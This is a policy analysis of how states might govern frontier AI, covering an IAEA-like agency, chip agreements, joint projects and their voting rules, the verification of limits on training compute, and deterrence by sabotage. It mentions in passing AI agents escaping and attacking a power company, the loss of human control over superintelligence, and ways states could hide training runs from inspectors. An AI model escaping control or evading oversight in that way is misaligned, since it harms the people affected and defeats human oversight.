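Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would check companies and data centres directly. It would follow the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. The AI agency would grow out of the national institutes that already test models. These institutes would agree on common tests and turn them into standards, and the agency would later begin to inspect data centres.

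An agency like this needs a way to make countries cooperate. The IAEA got one from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which members export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only if the agency's safeguards apply to it. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement to do the same for advanced AI chips. A country that failed its inspections would keep the chips it had but couldn't buy large numbers of new ones, and its developers would fall behind as the old chips became obsolete. This punishment would take a year or more to have much effect, so it couldn't stop a country from completing a dangerous training run on chips it already owned.

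The comparison with nuclear material is strongest for the supply chain. According to Belfield, each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, most of them in the United States or allied countries. He would control only about one in 400,000 chips. Training clusters, like enrichment plants, are hard to hide.

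The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker for a facility's output. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by measuring what is left, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Inspectors can also usually tell reactor fuel from bomb material, because most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5 percent and weapons use about 90 percent. No similar measurement separates a model that protects banks from one that attacks them. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, and that amount stays fixed, while the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. An AI agency would therefore have to keep lowering its thresholds, which would bring more companies under inspection each time.

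Whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked well enough to be a model for AI depends on what the AI version is meant to achieve. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. India, Israel and Pakistan built theirs outside the treaty, and North Korea left it. Belfield could call a similar record for AI a success because he wants to make frontier development safer, but Scher and colleagues could not, since they believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere might kill everyone.

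The NPT also let five countries keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. An AI version would let America and its allies keep building frontier models while deciding who else could buy the chips. Belfield expects this to annoy large buyers such as Saudi Arabia, and he thinks rivalry and fear of espionage would probably keep China out. He replies that American export controls already deny China the best chips, and that his agreement would at least give it a way to earn them.

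The United States briefly tried conditional access to AI chips without an agency. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups with different levels of access. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before most companies would have had to comply. A chip agreement that depends on one country's export rules could end just as quickly.

### Building it together

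Belfield also proposes that America and its allies train frontier models jointly through a public-private partnership. The governments could include Britain, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Canada, and the companies could include Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They would begin with one pilot training run and invest more only if it went well.

Private developers would join gradually, without a law forcing them to. The partnership would order each new generation of chips in advance, and eventually it might be the only buyer. After its training run, it would sell the chips to companies and either license the model to them or let them use it remotely. A company that refused to join could still train models, but always on older hardware.

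Belfield ranks this partnership above both a private project and a purely national one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse. He ranks it second to a national project for security, and last of the three for feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and some depend on how much say the allies would have. For example, he argues that China would be less afraid of a surprise attack because an American president couldn't easily persuade several allies to join one in secret. But he also expects Washington to make the decisions and merely consult the allies, and allies who can only complain or leave are a weak safeguard against a secret order to attack.

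His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid different amounts and got different levels of access. The programme also shows how a partnership can punish a member, as the United States expelled Turkey in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system.

Sharing the cost was one of Belfield's main arguments, but it is weaker now. He expected a leading project to need hundreds of billions of dollars, more than companies could easily risk, and the four largest American spenders now invest that much every year. The allies' best contribution today would be the chip supply chain, since the most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and most of the best chips from Taiwan. In theory the allies could use that as leverage, and he thinks they might even threaten to build a rival project, but he doubts they would go through with it because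 several of them rely on America for their defence.

MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be more exclusive. One international consortium would be the only body allowed to build advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. The members would share the benefits, and companies could still make narrower systems. The plan combines a joint project with a halt like the one in the draft treaty. Its proposers deliberately did not address the hardest questions, which are whether governments would agree to it and what rules would enforce the ban.

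CERN is an awkward model for strategic AI, although people often call any joint project a "CERN for AI". CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish or otherwise share its results. A centre with those rules could study how to make models safe, and rivals could join it with little risk, but it would not slow private developers. If it trained frontier models, it would have to either publish work that could help an attacker or abandon the openness that made CERN acceptable to everyone. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese frontier project neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of theft.

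### How the votes would fall

Researchers at Forethought have suggested Intelsat, founded in 1964, as a model for an international AGI project. Unlike CERN, which gives each member one vote whatever it pays, Intelsat tied votes to investment. The United States began with about 61 percent of the votes. But an important decision needed a total at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's share, so the United States could block a proposal but couldn't pass one alone. New rules in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 percent, shared the excess equally among the others, and normally required two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four members.

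Suppose seven countries fund a joint AI project. The United States pays 55 percent, Japan 12, Germany 9, Britain 8, France 7, South Korea 5 and the Netherlands 4. They have to decide whether to start a training run ten times larger than the last one. The United States, Japan and South Korea are in favour, and the four European members want to wait.

| Voting rule | Votes in favour | Votes needed | Result |
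|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 3 countries | 7 countries | They wait |
| One country, one vote | 3 countries | 4 countries | They wait |
| Votes by contribution | 72% | Over 50% | The run starts |
| Intelsat, 1964 | 72% | 67.5% | The run starts |
| Intelsat, 1973 | 62%, from 3 countries | Two-thirds, from 4 countries | They wait |

If votes simply followed contributions, America could start the run with no support at all. Under the 1964 rule it would need allies, and Japan alone would leave it half a point short. Under the 1973 rule the cap would cut America to 40 percent and give each of the others an extra 2.5 points. It would then have to win over one European country. (Intelsat also let nearly all its governors act together whatever their shares, a rule that makes sense only for a much larger board.)

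The question put to a vote matters as much as the voting rule. A rule that makes agreement difficult will slow the project if each training run needs approval, but will speed it up if work continues until the members vote to stop. With 38 percent of the votes under the 1973 rule, the four European countries could block a new run but couldn't halt one already under way. A project meant to be cautious should therefore require a vote to continue.

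Votes are also harder to enforce if one member hosts the computers. Belfield would put the data centres in the United States for security. An American president who lost a vote could order the staff to carry on, and the other members would have to decide whether to withhold money and chipmaking equipment.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed international ownership of an earlier dangerous technology, atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for an authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect and license everything else. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up after the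 controls were working.

The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned before controls were in place, not after, and it refused to give up its veto. On 30 December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Stalin had already made that bomb a priority, so a better plan might have failed too. But the two disputed terms would cause problems again. In an allied AI partnership, America would keep its lead while asking China to trust it, just as Baruch asked the Soviet Union to trust America. The draft superintelligence treaty avoids this by stopping both countries at once and leaving each a veto. But a country accused of cheating can then block the inspection, which is the enforcement problem described above and the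 reason Baruch wanted to abolish the veto.

In one respect, an agreement is easier to reach today than in 1946, when only one side had anything to give up. America and China both have strong models now, so each could offer the other a real concession.

### What governments have proposed

Official proposals are much more modest. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Chinese officials said it would coordinate rules and help developing countries benefit from AI. Its role would resemble the IAEA's technology sharing more than its inspections, and it wouldn't limit training runs.

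In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research without telling governments what to do, and both deal only with non-military AI. A shared account of the evidence could still help countries agree on a limit, since they are unlikely to do so if they disagree about the danger.

In September 2026 Finland led more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, in calling for compulsory testing of frontier models before release and for AI to remain under human control, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. The United States and China didn't sign, The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reports, and neither did Britain. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, urged the British government to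 sign, though he thought it wanted to stay close to Washington partly because Britain's AI Security Institute has special access to American models.

Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July, offered to act as an "honest broker". He told the UN General Assembly that month that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. A few hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

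Burnham gave more detail on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
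2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These four proposals overlap heavily with what Amodei asked for on the same day, but they leave out his speed limit. They include no limit on training and no penalty, so a country could meet all four while its companies raced to automate AI research, the danger Burnham had just described. The AI Security Institute told Burnham it was "highly uncertain" how fast AI would advance. That uncertainty makes it hard to choose a limit, but it is also a reason to agree in advance on what would trigger one.

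The Manchester summit is due on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham said that waiting until then would be too slow, as *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. The institute is to publish draft international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

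In September the leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats, Ed Davey, planned to call for a treaty to pause superintelligent AI and an agency modelled on the IAEA. More than 70 MPs and peers urged Burnham to support a legal ban on superintelligence and an international agreement against it, according to an opinion article in The Jakarta Post.

The G20 decides by consensus, so Trump could block the compact, and his September speech suggests he would resist anything binding. But he couldn't stop Britain and the countries behind the Finnish declaration from requiring the same tests before a company sells a frontier model to their citizens. American developers would then have to take the tests or give up those markets. Either choice would affect the release of models much more than their training.

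## Whether rival states could keep an agreement on pace

A treaty on AI training would last only if each government believed the others were obeying it. Unlike a nuclear test, a training run produces no explosion or fallout, so inspectors would mostly have to look for the computers that carry it out. How hard those computers are to find depends on the size of the run.

### How many chips a secret run needs

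In practice, an Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 29,000 such chips for 100 days, and a run of 10^24 needs about 290. The table assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Its last column also assumes that the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by about two-thirds a year.

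| Training run | Chips for 100 days | Power | Chips for the same ability three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | 11 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 110 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 1,100 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | 11,000 |

A site with 29,000 chips uses as much electricity as more than 30,000 American homes. It needs its own substation and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can see. But 290 chips fit into about ten racks, and an ordinary factory could hide them. A cheat willing to wait a year would need only about 80 chips to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP. A limit of 10^26 would therefore be fairly easy to check from outside, but the draft superintelligence treaty's stricter limit of 10^24 would not.

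Small errors in counting chips also matter more at the lower limit. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). If inspectors lost track of 1 percent of them, and those chips were as fast as the one assumed here, the missing chips could carry out about 20 runs of 10^24 FLOP at once, but only a fifth of a 10^26 FLOP run.

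Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit. In three years, about 1,100 chips could produce what takes 29,000 today. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring it closer to a scale too small for inspectors to detect.

Spreading a run over many sites has a similar effect. The chips in a run have to exchange updates, which used to require putting them in one building. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a training method that matched ordinary training in their tests with 500 times less communication. A year later the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on computers across three continents. That run used only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so it doesn't prove that anyone could train a frontier model this way. If it were possible, a state might divide 29,000 chips among 100 sites that each looked like a small business.

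Spreading a secret project across many sites makes a cheating state more likely to be caught, because every site needs staff who might talk and equipment that somebody has to buy. If each of 100 sites had an independent 2 percent chance of exposure, inspectors would have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one.

### What inspectors could use

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
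|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures, heat and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Works now, but misses small sites |
| Registry of chip production | How many chips exist and who bought them | Could start now for new chips; older ones need a count |
| Inspections and cameras at declared data centres | Whether anyone has added, removed or rewired chips | Works now if the host allows it |
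| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a chip is | Needs testing at scale |
| Devices that record what chips compute | Whether a declared site broke the limit | Needs research |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret sites and false records | Works now, but unpredictably |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a chip registry that would begin at the factories. The key companies in the chip supply chain would register their production facilities with a central verifier, which could then follow the chips to declared data centres. Data centres already have security cameras, but according to the paper, inspectors would more likely install their own and point them at the chips, to make sure nobody swapped the chips or changed the connections between them.

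Location checks rely on the speed of light. An inspector's server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. This would help catch smuggling, but it wouldn't show what the chip is doing.

It is hardest to verify that a state isn't training a forbidden model, because such training looks much like training a permitted one or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data used in between. Inspectors would repeat the training for a few randomly chosen intervals and compare the results with the saved copies. Repeating 1 percent of a training run of 10^26 operations would take 290 chips for 100 days. Inspectors would also need a way to do this without learning the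 developer's secrets, and the method can't detect a run on chips that nobody declared.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. A state that cheated would have to defeat all six. But they find that many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to break them. Today's methods could therefore support a rule about very large data centres much better than a rule about what happens inside them.

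### Two arms-control treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each had inspected the other's work. American inspectors also spent 13 years outside a factory at Votkinsk that had made the banned SS-20. The factory still made a permitted missile with a similar first stage, so the treaty let the inspectors scan what left the factory to tell the two apart.

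The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, yet it built up a secret germ-weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The scale of the programme became clear to Western governments only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

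Besides inspection, these cases differ in how easily weapons can be hidden. Missiles are large and easy to count, while a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. AI resembles both, because inspectors could count the chips in a 40-megawatt data centre much as they counted missiles, but a run on 290 chips would be closer to a hidden laboratory. Nobody has an equivalent of the Votkinsk scanner for telling a forbidden computation from a permitted one.

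The INF Treaty also shows that inspections have to continue. They ended in 2001, and the United States later concluded that Russia had begun testing a forbidden cruise missile in the late 2000s, which Russia denied. The United States made the accusation publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. An AI agreement would fail if detection were this slow, because a training run might take only 100 days, and a state could copy the finished model before anyone objected.

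### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Even good inspections would fail if governments would rather race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence is really a reason not to:

1. A state races because it thinks superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage.
2. If that is true, a rival about to lose has a strong reason to attack first.
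3. Hurrying leaves less time to learn how to control the system, so the winner may lose control of it.
4. A winner that does keep control gives a few people enough power to threaten its own democracy.

They conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers mutual restraint to winning a race and races only because it doubts the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whether or not the other does.

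An example with invented scores shows how verification could help rival states keep an agreement. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, racing while the other holds back is worth 2, both racing is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. If a government assigns probability *p* to its rival holding back, restraint has an expected value of 3*p* and racing 1 + *p*, so restraint is better if *p* is above one half. Now suppose inspectors would expose a breach early enough for the other side to respond, which raises the value of holding back while the other races from 0 to 0.8. Restraint is then better if *p* is above one sixth. Even imperfect verification can therefore make an agreement possible, by reducing how confident each government must be that the other will hold back.

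But the conclusion depends on those preferences. If a government thought racing alone was worth 4, it would race whatever it expected its rival to do, and inspections would help only if they led to a penalty. A leader who expects to control superintelligence easily might think this way. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

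Katzke and Futerman could reply that easy control would remove only the third step, since a country facing permanent defeat would still have reason to attack. This reply works if the advantage would be decisive. If AI instead gives each side a series of smaller advantages, the danger of a first strike falls, but there is also less reason to race. The argument is therefore more persuasive against people who want to race for a decisive advantage than against those who want faster AI for ordinary economic reasons.

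### Deterrence by sabotage

Even without a treaty, rival states might hold back if each expected the other to attack rather than lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes this idea. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project. It could begin by spying, then secretly disrupt a training run, attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Each side would go slowly because it expected the other to respond this way. The three think this already roughly describes the situation between the great powers.

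Threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects is appealing because it requires no treaty or trust. Barnett and Scher agree that such a threat could slow AI with little cooperation. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium under this approach, compared with high under a national project, but they rate the risk of war as high. They also point out that the approach requires an awkward level of security, with AI projects secure enough to keep out criminals but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage.

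AI projects would also become harder to detect as methods improved. A spy agency can easily find a 400-megawatt data centre, but in three years an equally capable system might need only 11,000 chips, perhaps spread across several sites. Inspection and sabotage would then both fail because rival states could not find the projects. Supporters can answer that the largest projects will keep growing and that a reasonable chance of discovery is enough to deter a state from cheating.

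Another objection is that AI improves gradually, so no single event clearly justifies an attack. The two sides could agree on a red line, such as AI that does most AI research by itself, but each would have trouble telling when the other had crossed it. Even METR's evaluators, working inside Anthropic, found the evidence on this hard to interpret. A foreign government would know less and might attack by mistake or too late.

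The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. A cyberattack that spoils a training run may delay a project by only a few weeks, so it might not deter a determined government. Bombing a data centre would cause a much longer delay, but if the owner had nuclear weapons, the attack could start a war that did far more harm than the delay was worth. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest making the steps of retaliation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities. This would reduce casualties and misunderstandings, but a president whose country had been bombed would still be under pressure to retaliate.

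The threat of sabotage can also make verification harder. An enemy could use a list of declared data centres to choose targets, which would give a government that fears attack a reason to leave sites off the list. Satellites can find the biggest sites anyway, so the problem is worst for smaller ones, where inspectors rely most on governments to declare them.

VOA reports that on 22 November Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are.

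### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump set low expectations for his September summit with President Xi Jinping. He said that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

The two governments nevertheless announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference between them is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round that month, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that Trump said on 29 September that he didn't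 want to work with Xi on governing AI.

An incident channel could still be useful. If American AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would need a quick way to say that it hadn't ordered an attack. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" includes a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the newspaper that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

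Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This agreement is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but even less formal. VOA notes that it wasn't in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says the governments haven't explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance.

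China's account was more general. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither leader is reported to have offered to slow training.

UDN reported that the second round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether that round happened or what it produced. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

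Observer reports that China sees American AI executives' calls for a slowdown as a coordinated effort to stop it catching up. This suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic and OpenAI support the three export bills now before Congress. The executives' safety concerns may be sincere, but equal restrictions on future training would still leave America ahead, and China would have to accept that while also losing access to chips.

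### How chip controls buy time and cost trust

Export controls can slow a rival without its consent. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would rent nearly a third of its advanced compute in overseas data centres and get another 7 percent through smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If America closed both routes and China couldn't replace the chips, a training run using all of China's advanced compute would take about 165 days instead of 100.

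That is close to an upper limit, because China can replace some of them. Huawei's 572,000 chips are up from just over 300,000 in the same months of 2025. In the Townhall article, a former congressman argues that controls encourage such growth. In 1998 he voted to restrict exports of American satellites, and foreign companies responded by building satellites without American parts. The comparison is fair, but selling more chips might not stop China from making its own. The Trump administration eased licensing for Nvidia's H200 chip in January (Mondaq, 2026, *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*), but Beijing reportedly planned to approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). Bessent said in November that China had ordered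 few H200s and was probably "many years behind" with its own chips.

American export controls have visibly damaged trust between the United States and China. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rules took effect three days after the announcement, on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said they violated the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. It still extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals on 24 November, so the trade truce has survived for now.

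Export controls could help an agreement if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspections. China has reason to doubt such an offer, because American policy changes so often. The United States loosened the rules in January and tightened them in November. In the same week that it tightened them, Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its better Blackwell chips to China in two or three years.

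Congress may soon make the controls harder to trade away. The MATCH Act would write today's restrictions on chipmaking equipment into law, so no president could lift them alone, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. It would also give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American rules, including those on servicing machines that Chinese factories already own. The version of the AI Overwatch Act that a House committee approved in January would give Congress 30 days to review chip exports and would forbid sales of chips better than the H200. Putting the controls into law would make them more predictable than orders that change every few months, but would leave a president less to offer China.

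Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three bills to the final defence bill, and that his was the last approval they needed from congressional leaders to be included. Both chambers must still pass the defence bill, and Trump must sign it. His administration commented on the texts of the three bills in November but did not endorse them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

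The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the tracking mechanisms in the third measure, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". If the tracking worked, it would give location checks the large-scale trial they need before a treaty could rely on them. But Beijing already worries about tracking in Nvidia's hardware, and it would be hard to persuade China that a device America had first used to enforce its own export rules was a neutral way to verify a treaty.
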